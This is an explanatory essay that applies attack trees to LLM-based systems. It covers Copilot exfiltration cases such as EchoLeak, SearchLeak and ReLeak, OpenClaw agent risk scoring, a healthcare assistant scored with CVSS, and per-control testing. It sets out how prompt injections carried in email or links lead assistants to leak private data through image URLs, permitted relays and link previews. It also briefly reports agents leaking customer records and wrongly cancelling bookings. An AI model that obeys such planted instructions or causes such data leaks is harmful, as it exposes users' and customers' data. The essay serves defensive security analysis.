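The programmer Willison thinks Microsoft forgot to apply the filter to the less common way of writing a link (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a commentary with the same title as Ravia's post). An attack tree could have helped, because "put an outside link in the answer" is an OR with an entry for each form that the software will display as a link. The forms are documented, so an analyst could have listed them and checked which ones the filter covered.

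Drawn that way, the tree has a branch that goes around the link filter. On this branch the minimal sets are smaller:

{classifier, click} and {classifier, content policy}

A design document would still have listed three controls, but an attacker who used the uncovered form faced only a classifier on the link path, and a classifier plus one other control on the image path. A classifier is expected to miss some attacks.

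The content policy can be treated the same way. Each permitted address is a possible route for data to leave, so the policy should have an OR node beneath it with one branch per address. Ravia prints the list as of 2025, which has 29 different entries. Of these, 11 permit every subdomain of a site, including all of Teams, SharePoint and Bing. For each entry, the analyst would check whether anything at that address fetches other addresses on request.

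That question was familiar in 2025. Security engineers had known for more than a decade about server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an attacker choose what a server fetches.

But the question is hard to answer, because an entry that permits every subdomain of Teams covers all the services that Microsoft runs there, now and in future. The team that wrote Copilot's policy may not have known that one of these services would fetch any address it received, and possibly nobody had considered that service as a way to get data out of Copilot. A diagram could not have revealed this behaviour. The researchers found it through a search that Ravia describes as tedious, and they looked at SharePoint before they reached Teams.

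An analyst could still have assumed that some relay existed without knowing where. Under that assumption, with the classifier and the link filter also bypassed, no control would be left to stop the attack on the image path. The tree would have given Microsoft a reason to shorten the list of allowed domains or search it for relays before somebody else did, though it could not have predicted what the search would find.

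### The same branch in 2026

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but other researchers soon used the same branch of the attack tree again. *SearchLeak*, which the security company Varonis published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to The Next Web, Microsoft had given the vulnerability a number on 4 June and rated it critical.

SearchLeak began when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The instructions were in the link itself, not in an e-mail that Copilot retrieved, and Copilot treated them as the user's own request. It then searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address.

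At this point, Microsoft had a control that should have turned the image into harmless text, but it acted only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by then. The researchers got past the next control, the content policy, with a Bing service that fetches images from addresses it receives.

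Bing was already on the list that Ravia printed in 2025. So the last part of the EchoLeak branch, an image request that leaves through a permitted Microsoft service, was still open a year later, but through a different entry on the list. Varonis now advises security teams to review every permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on 3 December 2026. They came from the EchoLeak team, which now works for Cato Networks, the company that bought Aim Security. One of the attacks again put data into an image address and used Bing to pass it on. Microsoft patched that attack on 15 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. This was five months after Varonis publicly described a Bing relay.

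It is not clear why SearchLeak's fix left this possible. Varonis says SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by repairing any one of them. Repairing the link that carried instructions, for example, would have stopped SearchLeak but left the relay available to other attacks, because blocking one path does not remove a weak step that other paths share. ReLeak may instead have used a different part of Bing.

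The other two ReLeak attacks used new branches of the attack tree. In one, Copilot wrote private data into a web address inside a document, and Microsoft's background software later visited the address. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the visit could happen after the chat had ended. In the other, Copilot ran code that contacted the attacker's server directly, although Microsoft's documentation said the code environment blocked outgoing traffic. The browser's content policy did not apply to either request because neither came from the user's browser.

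All three started with an e-mail and got past Microsoft's injection classifier. The researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, which makes it easier to keep trying until a classifier misses one. Cato knew of no affected customers.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another way to get data out of Copilot, in the consumer version. A link could start a malicious request, and Copilot then sent the data out through its own feature for reading web pages. This attack also avoided the browser's image policy, because Copilot made the web request itself. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026.

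Aim, Cato and Varonis all sell security products, which gives them a reason to make such findings sound alarming. But Microsoft patched the vulnerabilities, and the accounts agree on the basic mechanism. The claim of harm is weaker, since none of these researchers reported an actual theft.

### Which fixes would have stood on every path

Reddy and Gujral propose a long list of defences and rate eight of them against the steps of EchoLeak. They refer to "our tests" in a note beside the ratings, but they say in the limitations section that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are reasoned opinions. Rating each defence step by step can also hide its position in the tree. For example, they mark a rule that separates outside content from internal data as failing against zero-click theft, but elsewhere they say that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule. The second judgement is right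 for EchoLeak, because the attack can't use an image to send out private data if the e-mail never reaches the model together with that data.

The table places five of their proposals on the paths that begin with an e-mail. The placements follow from the tree and don't show how often each defence would hold.

| Proposed fix | Link that the victim clicks | Image that loads automatically | Documents and code in ReLeak |
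|---|---|---|---|
| Keep outside e-mail away from internal data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark outside text as untrusted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict the links and images in an answer | Yes | Yes | Only if it also checks files and code |
| Shorten the content policy's list | No | Yes | No |
| Load images only from signed addresses | No | Yes | No |

The measures in the last two rows would have helped against the zero-click version of EchoLeak, but a victim could still have clicked the link. A shorter list of permitted addresses works only if it leaves out every relay. Reddy and Gujral advise permitting only the company's own necessary addresses and avoiding entries that cover all subdomains. Avoiding those entries matters more here, because Teams, SharePoint and Bing all belong to Microsoft.

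Restricting the answer is a control on both EchoLeak paths. Permitting a few known forms of text and discarding the rest would be more reliable than looking for forbidden links, since the original filter failed on a form it did not recognise. The check should also apply to the full address, because a rule that accepts anything on a Microsoft domain would accept the Teams relay. SearchLeak shows that the check has to happen before the browser displays any of the answer.

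Human approval is harder to place in the attack tree. Reddy and Gujral suggest asking the user for consent when the assistant attempts an external action. A prompt tied to Copilot's own actions would not have appeared in EchoLeak, because the browser requested the image. Approval would be a control on the image path only if the software asked before displaying the image.

The measures in the first two rows cover the most paths because they act before the attack branches. Willison argues that this kind of theft needs private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. These conditions form an AND, so removing any one of them stops the theft. The last is hard to remove completely because researchers have kept finding new ways to get data out of Copilot. Keeping outside text from mixing with private data stops all the e-mail attacks at once.

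Marking outside text as untrusted works only if the model acts on the marks, so it can fail in much the same way as the classifier. A fixed rule about which material Copilot may combine is stronger, but it makes the assistant less useful. An employee could no longer ask whether a supplier's latest e-mail agrees with the company's contract, and companies buy Copilot to answer questions like that.

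Some customers may have had this option before the fix. Aim's original page says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore outside e-mail, while Ravia says that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added such options. That would explain the disagreement if Aim was describing the patched product.

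Even the fixed rule can fail if the conversation already contains private data. Reddy and Gujral would make an exception when the user asks for a summary of a particular outside e-mail. But EchoLeak could take anything in the model's context, including earlier messages in the chat. If the user had discussed a confidential contract earlier, the summary would put the e-mail and the private data in the same context again, unless Copilot started the summary in a fresh session. The rule also doesn't stop SearchLeak or the link that started CoSnitch, because in those attacks the malicious instructions arrived as the user's own request.

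## OpenClaw: why a sandbox did not lower the risk of data theft

The EchoLeak researchers found Copilot's open paths by attacking it. Threat modelling is a way to look for such paths beforehand, without attacking the system. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with attack trees and applies the method to OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram.

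The imaginary user is a developer who runs a small online booking platform alone. The agent answers customers' e-mails, runs commands on the developer's computer, browses the web and queries the database of customers, bookings and invoices. OpenClaw can run its commands in a sandbox, which here is a container (a sealed-off environment on the same computer) with no network connection. The risk of customer data theft scored 9 out of 9 both with and without the sandbox, even though cutting off the network sounds like a good way to stop data from leaving.

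### Four stages

The analyst starts with a data flow diagram, which shows where information enters the system, where the system stores it and who can send it. This step also produces a list of seven assets that need protection, including the database and the developer's messaging accounts.

To assess impact, the analyst next chooses realistic sources of harm (a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents) and asks the business owner how bad it would be if each asset were leaked, changed without permission or made unavailable. The owner answers Low, Moderate or High. These answers lead to nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with High impact.

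The third stage is an attack tree with one of these scenarios at the root. The objectives under the root are joined by AND, so the attacker must achieve all of them. Each objective has techniques beneath it, and each technique has vectors, which are the places in this system where the technique could work, such as hidden instructions in a support e-mail. Any one vector is enough to achieve its objective.

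The last stage is scoring. For each vector, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the vector requires, which gives a "capability fit". The analyst also judges how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. A table combines the two:

| Capability fit | Success against controls: Low | Success against controls: Moderate | Success against controls: High |
|---|---|---|---|
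| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An objective's likelihood is the highest among its vectors, because an attacker will choose the easiest. The scenario's likelihood is the lowest among its objectives, because all of them must succeed. Risk is likelihood times impact, with Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

### Four ways out

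In the customer-data scenario, a malicious customer sends a support e-mail with instructions hidden in an attachment. The tree looks like this:

- Steal other customers' records (AND)
  - Make the agent follow the hidden instructions
  - Send the records out (OR)
    - Run a command that contacts the attacker's server
    - Send an e-mail
    - Show an image in Telegram with the records in its address, which loads automatically
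    - Show a link in Telegram with the records in its address, which the developer must click

Van hamme and colleagues assume that the injection will succeed. They score it High in every configuration, because the agent is supposed to read customers' e-mails. The result therefore depends on the four exits.

The sandbox closes only the first. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandboxing*, the gateway program stays outside the container even when sandboxing is on. The gateway handles the agent's connections to chat and e-mail, as OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains. Cutting the container off from the network therefore does not block e-mails or Telegram replies.

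To block the other ways data can leave, Van hamme and colleagues add a list of permitted e-mail recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites web addresses containing data in the agent's replies. They give scores for no controls, the sandbox alone and all three controls. The other rows in this table follow from their rules.

| Controls in place | Command | E-mail | Image | Link | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
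| None | High | High | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Sandbox | Low | High | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Sandbox and recipient list | Low | Low | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Sandbox and output cleaning | Low | High | Low | Low | 9 |
| Recipient list and output cleaning | High | Low | Low | Low | 9 |
| All three | Low | Low | Low | Low | 3 |

The sandbox still matters, because without it the other two controls also leave the risk at 9. Any of the three can appear worthless if the developer adds it first and decisive if the developer adds it last.

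If we assume the injection, the minimal cut sets are {sandbox}, {recipient list} and {output cleaning}. Each control is therefore a single point of failure, which the score of 3 does not reflect.

### Do the exits deserve their "Low"?

The agent's job is to answer customers, so the recipient list has to include them. The attacker is a customer, so the agent can send the stolen records in an ordinary reply. The Low rating for e-mail makes sense only with a much stricter control, such as human approval of each reply.

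A list of permitted recipients would work better against an outsider. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenClaw agent received a casual request for the latest customer export, with no hidden instructions, and sent the details of 247 companies to an external address. Strict written instructions to verify identities did not prevent the leak, but a list that excluded that address would have. Varonis also recommends limiting the data that the agent can query according to who started the task. For the booking platform, a fixed rule could let the agent open only the sender's own records when it handles a support e-mail, which would protect the other customers however the attacker tried to send the data out.

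Van hamme and colleagues say in their appendix that the browser also runs outside the container, so it may be a fifth exit for data. Neither a list of e-mail recipients nor a filter on chat replies restricts which websites an agent visits, so the score of 3 requires some restriction on the browser as well. OpenClaw offers a separate sandbox for the browser, but data can still leave through a browser that can reach any website.

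The link is rated Moderate on the assumption that the developer has to click it, but the rating should be High unless the developer turns link previews off. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that Telegram, in OpenClaw's default setup, automatically requests a preview of a link, and that request sends the data out without a click. If the output filter catches images but misses some links, as the one in EchoLeak did, the risk would be 9 rather than 6. Willison (2024), in *21st August 2024*, had already discussed this danger for Slack and Discord.

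The agent queries the database by running commands, but a sandbox container without a network connection can't reach a database on another machine. A developer who opens a connection to fix this could also reopen the route for data theft that the sandbox was supposed to close.

The score of 3 also depends on the attacker being unskilled. In the lookup table, adding a control can lower an exit from High to Low only if the capability fit is Moderate. Van hamme and colleagues give the customer Low capability, so these exits must require Moderate skill. They give a competitor Moderate capability, which would make the fit High. The same three controls would then leave the likelihood at Moderate and the risk at 6.

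### A mistake in the booking records

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", and the platform cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment software attempts refunds.

For this to do damage, the agent must write a wrong command and the command must change the database. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the first as Moderate and the second as High because the agent has full access. The lower of these is Moderate, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. If the agent connects with a read-only database role, which can look up records but not alter them, the second likelihood becomes Low and the risk falls to 3.

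One control is enough here because every harmful command has to change the database. The sandbox makes no difference, since the agent needs the database to do its work.

The read-only role also blocks the developer's legitimate request. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that the database could instead hold each change until a person confirms it. With either option, the developer would have to deal with a file in the agent's workspace that contains the production database's login details. If those details allow changes, the agent could use them to get around the read-only role.

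### Limiting the agent or catching the injection

Van hamme and colleagues compare an injection to malicious code, which runs with its host program's permissions. Like Microsoft, they assume that some injections will get through, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They conclude that the most effective controls are architectural ones, which restrict what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI likewise tells companies that permissions must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

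This is a good argument for restricting how data can leave, but it doesn't show that injection is easy. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to e-mail an OpenClaw agent and get it to reveal a file of secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist injection, with a few lines of instructions. More than 6,000 e-mails failed to get the secrets.

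The test was easier for the agent than a real support inbox would be. Irarrázaval had told the agent not to reply, so attackers could not learn from its answers. At first the agent also read e-mails in batches, and an obvious attack made it treat the later messages as suspect. It noted in its memory that this appeared to be a security exercise. Still, rating every customer's injection High may be too pessimistic for a strong model.

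The scoring table also favours architectural controls. Suppose an excellent classifier made hidden instructions unlikely to succeed. Writing them takes little skill, so the customer's capability fit is High, and the table rates a High fit with a Low chance of success as Moderate. The classifier could lower the risk from 9 to 6 at best, while closing all the exits lowers it to 3.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to restrict an agent. Until there is a reliable way to detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

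- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three properties should have human approval or another reliable check. The developer's agent needs all three because it can't refuse e-mail from strangers and must read customer records to answer questions, so the practical choice is to supervise what it sends. The rule is quicker to apply than a full threat model, but it doesn't list the ways data can leave, so a developer who wants to remove property C still has to find them all.

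Each pair that the rule permits can also cause harm. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (simonw, 2025) objects that A and C can be harmful together even without private data. The booking mistake requires only B and C. For A and B, Van hamme and colleagues describe a web page that makes the agent run a database query so heavy that the booking platform stops working, although the query changes no records and sends nothing out. Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst results of prompt injection and says it does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

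Meta also recommends defence in depth and offers a classifier to use alongside the rule. This is worthwhile because, with a classifier in front of the agent, the minimal cut sets become {classifier, sandbox}, {classifier, recipient list} and {classifier, output cleaning}. Bypassing one control is then no longer enough to steal data through any of these exits. However, a classifier that looks for hidden instructions might not catch a plausible request like the one in Varonis' test.

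MATRA's score would not show this improvement. The exits are already rated Low, and the scenario takes the lowest likelihood among its steps, so making injection less likely does not change the score. Suppose one injection in ten gets past the classifier and one attempt in ten gets past the controls on the exits. If the failures are independent, one attack in a hundred succeeds, but taking the lower likelihood gives one in ten.

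### Ratings and missing branches

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are expert judgements, but say that coarse scales limit the subjectivity. The booking scenario shows how much one judgement can matter. The impact table rates accidental damage to the database as Moderate, but the scenario uses High because MATRA takes the worst rating from any source of harm. With the Moderate rating, the risk would start at 4 and fall to 2. The read-only role would help just as much, but the developer might fix something else first.

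Coarse scales also hide reductions in risk. A scenario with High impact can't score below 3, however many controls the developer adds. At the top of the scale, the score stays at 9 even though the sandbox closes one of the four exits. The unchanged score is right for an attacker who will find the easiest exit. But the sandbox would stop a careless attacker who tries only the command, so it does reduce the actual risk somewhat.

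Taking the highest likelihood among the vectors can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose there are five independent paths, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. An attacker who can try all five has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.7⁵), but the score is the same as for one such path. Van hamme and colleagues admit that their rule may understate the risk from several moderate paths, and advise analysts to look at all the feasible vectors, not just the easiest.

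They also admit that their trees may be incomplete. This is likely for OpenClaw, because researchers keep finding flaws in it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 security advisories for the software, some of them for flaws in the component that decides which commands may run. A control with an undiscovered flaw can keep its Low rating for months.

Their defence is that a tree makes gaps easy to locate and repair. This is true for link previews, where the analyst only has to change one rating. It is also true for one of the cases MITRE (2026) investigated, in which an OpenClaw add-on contained a malicious prompt. The add-on is another way to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions, so it fits under an objective already in the tree.

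In another of MITRE's cases, a researcher found that a malicious web link could let an attacker run code through OpenClaw after one click. An attacker who can run code on the developer's computer doesn't have to manipulate the model, so this attack needs a new branch directly under the root. If the code runs outside the container, the sandbox, the recipient list and the output filter do not apply to that branch.

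## A healthcare assistant: comparing sets of controls by effect and cost

The OpenClaw threat model compared sets of controls by the risk that remained. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) also compares their costs. Its example is a healthcare provider's assistant that patients and clinicians use by typing questions into a web application. A program called the orchestrator plans the steps of an answer, fetches patient records, calls outside services such as translators and clinical databases, and passes the material to a language model. The assistant is a typical design, not a product in use, so all the results are estimates based on a diagram.

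The attacker may aim to alter medical procedures (for example, by corrupting a drug recommendation), leak patient records, or disrupt access to them. Each goal has its own attack-defence tree. Most paths have two stages, the preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and the execution, which is the attack itself. To disrupt access, for instance, an attacker might find that the assistant has no limit on the number of queries, then flood it with prompts. Because the order matters, Nagaraja and Bahsi join the stages with an "ordered AND".

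### Scoring a path

The scores come from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which is also the standard behind EchoLeak's severity scores. One part of CVSS measures exploitability, meaning how easy an attack is to carry out:

E = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

| Metric | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
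| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A higher score means an easier attack. The maximum, 3.89, is for a low-complexity attack over the network that requires no account and no action by another person.

For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a known software vulnerability that resembles the attack step and reuse its published values. As in MATRA, an OR takes the highest score among its entries, and an AND, ordered or not, takes the lowest.

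The paper also counts an execution as high complexity if most of its preconditions have high complexity, or if there is a tie. It calls the tie rule conservative, but high complexity lowers the score, so the rule favours the defender.

Here is their path for altering a medical procedure through prompt injection, with the score for each leaf:

- Alter a medical procedure through prompt injection (ordered AND)
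  - Gain control of what reaches the model (OR)
    - Take over a user's account: 2.84
    - Take over a user's computer: 3.89
    - Misuse one's own account: 2.84
    - Steal a session key or API key: 2.07
    - Intercept the web session: 2.22
  - Inject the instructions (OR)
    - Directly, in a prompt: 3.89
    - Indirectly, through a translator, knowledge base or tool: 3.89

Taking over an account requires low privileges, so it scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. The easiest foothold is the user's computer, which scores 3.89. Four of the five footholds have low complexity, so the execution stage keeps its low complexity and also scores 3.89. The lower of the two stage scores is therefore 3.89.

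The score includes harm only at the root of the attack tree, where Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the effect on the integrity of medical information as High. This adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, for a total of 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 and classes as "High".

### What the controls buy

A control changes one or more of the metrics. Device binding, which ties a session to an approved computer, raises the complexity of taking over a user's computer to "high" and the privileges required from "none" to "low". This lowers the leaf's score from 3.89 to 1.62. Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions changes user interaction from "none" to "required".

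The preconditions-first portfolio has a control for every foothold: multi-factor authentication and short-lived session tokens for hijacked accounts, device binding, role-based permissions for malicious users, restricted API keys, and stronger encryption of the web session. The guardrails-first portfolio has no controls for the footholds and instead protects the prompt by normalising unusual text, separating instructions from data, and blocking attempts to override the assistant's instructions. The combined portfolio adds human approval to the precondition controls.

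Each control has a cost level from 1 (a small configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme). The levels cover engineering, infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users.

| Controls | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Severity | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Device binding only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Preconditions first | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
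| Guardrails first | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Combined | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Device binding alone helps only a little because the attacker can take over an account instead. Controls on every foothold reduce the path's exploitability by 58 per cent, and the guardrails reduce it by 43 per cent.

The cost column gives the range of cost levels among the individual controls in each portfolio, not their total. "Preconditions first" therefore looks no more expensive than device binding alone, although it includes device binding and five other controls. "Guardrails first" is probably the cheapest of the three portfolios, but a hospital can't tell from the table how much reduction it would get for its money.

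Human approval has the highest cost level and doesn't lower the path score. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it can keep a company from "double-paying" for protection. They still see a case for approval as a fail-safe. The two portfolios both score 1.62 only while every control works.

### Bypassing one control at a time

Nagaraja and Bahsi did not test what happens when a control fails. The table below is a new calculation from their leaf scores and rules. To model a failure, the calculation restores the values a step had before the control was applied, then recomputes the path. A dash means the portfolio does not include the control.

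| Control bypassed | Preconditions first | Guardrails first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| All three guardrails | – | 3.89 | – |
| Human approval | – | – | 1.62 |
| Device binding | 3.89 | – | 1.62 |
| Multi-factor authentication and short-lived tokens | 2.84 | – | 1.62 |
| Role-based permissions | 2.22 | – | 1.62 |
| API key restrictions | 2.07 | – | 1.62 |
| Stronger encryption | 2.22 | – | 1.62 |

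If guardrails are added first, an attacker who gets past them is back at 3.89, because nothing has made the footholds harder to gain. The attacker must defeat all three guardrails, since any one of them keeps the complexity high, but a single prompt might defeat them all. A false instruction in ordinary clinical language has no strange characters to normalise and no obvious override for a filter to catch.

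The preconditions-first set can fail just as badly. If device binding is bypassed, the path returns to 3.89 even though the other five controls still work, because the attacker uses the compromised computer.

In the combined portfolio, an attacker who gets past human approval still needs a foothold. All five are harder than before, and the easiest are taking over a computer and intercepting the session, both at 1.62. If device binding fails instead, approval still protects the execution. (The 1.62 in that row assumes that the approval step keeps the complexity high by itself, as the paper's table suggests. If the high complexity comes from the preconditions, the score rises to 2.84, and the same is true for the row on multi-factor authentication and tokens.)

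The minimal cut sets show the difference more clearly. The "preconditions first" portfolio has four single points of failure: device binding, role-based permissions, API key restrictions and encryption. Its fifth cut set contains both multi-factor authentication and short-lived tokens. The combined portfolio adds human approval to every set, so bypassing one control is never enough for the attack to succeed. The path score doesn't show this because it takes the lower of the two stages.

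The majority rule for complexity also makes some bypasses look less serious than they are. If a malicious clinician gets around the role-based permissions, that foothold scores 2.84, but the path scores only 2.22 because most of the other footholds have become more complex. Stronger encryption doesn't make it harder for this clinician to write a malicious prompt, so 2.84 seems the better figure.

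### Paths that avoid the preconditions

The tree requires an attacker to gain a foothold before an indirect injection. But someone who plants instructions in an outside knowledge base doesn't need a clinician's account or computer, just as the EchoLeak researchers needed only to send an e-mail. This attack should have its own branch, without any of the precondition controls.

The preconditions-first portfolio does nothing against planted text, while the guardrails-first portfolio has three controls that might stop it. The combined portfolio has only human approval on this branch, which makes approval a single point of failure. Approval may not apply at all, because the person approves high-impact actions and the attack might only need to show a patient a wrong answer. Keeping the guardrails in the combined portfolio would give the branch another layer.

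An attacker can also alter medical procedures without prompt injection, through poor session handling, errors in the orchestrator or tampering with the model. Each of these paths scores 3.89 without controls, so reducing prompt injection to 1.62 leaves the goal as a whole at 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, a companion study of the same assistant, warn that hardening the prompt interface may make model poisoning or session hijacking the main danger. They calculate that controls on either the preconditions or the execution can reduce the orchestrator path to 1.62, but the hospital would still have to pay for controls on the remaining paths.

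### Controls that only make an attack harder

In this model, a control makes a step harder but never removes it, which is reasonable for a classifier. However, the reduction in the score doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. If an analyst treats a filter as raising complexity from low to high, the score falls from 3.89 to 2.22 whether the filter misses half of all injections or one in a thousand.

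The model can badly understate the effect of withholding a permission. Suppose the hospital never gives the assistant permission to order a procedure. Raising the privileges required from none to high would reduce the execution score to 1.23 and the severity to 4.9, which is still "Medium". No combination of controls in the model can bring the severity of a network attack with this impact below 4.2. But if the hospital enforces the permission correctly, the assistant can't order the procedure at all, and the analyst should delete that step.

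Controls that limit the damage don't change the score either, because the impact at the root is fixed. If the assistant could open only the current patient's record, a leak would expose one person instead of thousands, but the score would be the same.

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, makes a similar choice in its 2026 draft scoring system for AI agents. Strong, tested controls multiply a score by 0.67, so they can lower a 9.0 only to 6.0. OWASP calls this limit provisional and justifies it by saying that agents are unpredictable. That argument is weaker for a tool the agent does not have, though OWASP's formula gives some credit for withholding tools because it counts broad tool access as one of ten factors that raise the score.

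OWASP also advises users of its system to treat scores within the same severity band as equal. All four sets of healthcare controls fall in the Medium band, so by that standard the hospital might as well choose the cheapest.

### Whether CVSS suits language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that CVSS is poorly suited to attacks on language models. They scored 56 attacks of seven types, and the attack vector was "network" for 55 of them. Most attacks required no privileges and no user interaction. Only attack complexity varied much, so the scores barely distinguished one attack from another.

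The scoring method may explain some of this. Three language models scored the attacks, and the researchers checked the results. The models sometimes gave different attacks identical scores, and in one case GPT-4o changed its answers only after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. Still, nearly all attacks on online models come over a network, as one would expect.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that CVSS becomes more informative when the analyst combines single attacks into paths. Their own results before adding controls don't support this, since 13 of the 15 branches across the three trees have the maximum score of 3.89. The OR rule contributes to this clustering, because one easy entry gives its whole group the maximum. They acknowledge the clustering and attribute it partly to their focus on internet-facing systems with no controls yet. They also concede that CVSS 3.1 cannot directly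 represent some attacks, such as trapping an agent in an expensive loop, and suggest moving to version 4.0.

Their better reply is that the tree shows where two equally scored paths differ, and that the useful number is how much the score changes when controls are added. But that change depends on how the analyst translates each control into metrics. If device binding raised only the complexity of taking over a computer, and not the privileges required, putting preconditions first would score 2.22, the same as putting guardrails first.

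## An e-mail assistant with five controls: testing whether each one holds

The scores for the healthcare assistant depend on an analyst's judgement of what each control does. A team that has built its controls can attack them and find out. The security architect Christian Schneider (2026), in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, describes how to do this one control at a time, with an attack tree to choose the controls and to work out what each result means for the whole system. (His name is easy to confuse with Bruce Schneier's.)

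Schneider is a consultant, and his post ends by offering threat-modelling workshops. He says controls often fail in testing, but he gives no client data, and the figures in his example are illustrative. In the post, he supposes that one of the controls stops 85 per cent of attacks, but in *Every Component Passed Review*, his slides for a talk, he puts the same kind of control at about 70 per cent.

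### Five steps to a leaked attachment

The example is a company assistant that reads e-mail, looks up internal documents, drafts replies and schedules meetings. An attacker sends an e-mail containing hidden instructions (an indirect prompt injection), and an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread. If the attack works, the assistant finds sensitive attachments and forwards them to the attacker.

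| Step | What has to happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hidden instructions survive the e-mail's arrival | Content scanning for text that resembles instructions |
| 2 | The assistant retrieves the e-mail for its task | Provenance filtering, which labels text by source and blocks suspicious text from untrusted sources |
| 3 | The assistant's plan changes from summarising to stealing | A goal check, which compares the plan with the assigned task |
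| 4 | The assistant chooses its file-access tool | Tool restriction, because a summary should not need that tool |
| 5 | The assistant sends the data to an outsider | An outbound allow-list and human approval |

The attacker needs all five steps, and the last one has two controls. The path therefore has one minimal cut set with six members:

{content scan, provenance filter, goal check, tool restriction, allow-list, approval}

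Two of the six controls on this path overlap. The content scan looks for text that resembles instructions, and so does the provenance filter when it decides what to block. An e-mail that reads like ordinary correspondence might get past both, just as the wording of the EchoLeak e-mail got it past Microsoft's classifier.

### Which controls to test first

Schneider would start with the provenance filter, the goal check and the pair of controls at the last step.

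Several attack paths pass through the provenance filter. A poisoned document in the company's library or a reply from a hacked outside service goes through the same retrieval system as the e-mail, so one set of tests covers all of them. The goal check is probably a classifier built on a language model, so its error rate has to be measured. The allow-list and the human approval are supposed to back each other up, so the tester needs to check whether each catches attacks that the other misses.

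Schneider also gives priority to single points of failure and to places where one program acts with another's authority, such as one agent handing a task to another. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, his companion guide to building the trees, Schneider (2026) has the analyst ask what would happen if an attacker bypassed each control or someone misconfigured it. This takes only a meeting, so it makes sense to do it before any testing.

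For steps joined by AND, he recommends testing the "weakest child", because the attack stops there if the control holds. This is good advice if he means the step that is hardest for the attacker. If he means the weakest control, its failure is weak evidence that the path is open, since the other controls may still stop the attack. A tester who wants to know whether the path is closed should test the control most likely to hold.

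In this example, that is probably the tool restriction, which Schneider does not pick. The company can enforce it as a fixed rule outside the model, and a basic test is to start a summary and try to open a file. If the software always blocks this, the path as drawn ends at step 4, whatever the error rate of the goal check. However, the tree may lack a branch for secrets in the e-mails themselves, which an attacker can ask for without needing the file tool. The goal check matters more on that branch because the tool restriction doesn't apply.

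### Testing a control directly

In a direct test, the tester skips the earlier controls. To test the goal check, the tester sends attacks straight to it, as though the e-mail had already got past the content scan and the provenance filter. To test the allow-list, the tester sends requests straight to the network filter. Schneider has the tester write down beforehand which claim is under test, what access the tester has and what counts as a failure.

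For the provenance filter, the tester supplies text from sources with different levels of trust, some of it containing injected instructions, then checks the labels and what the filter blocks. For the allow-list, the tester should also try to use a permitted site as a relay, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out that way.

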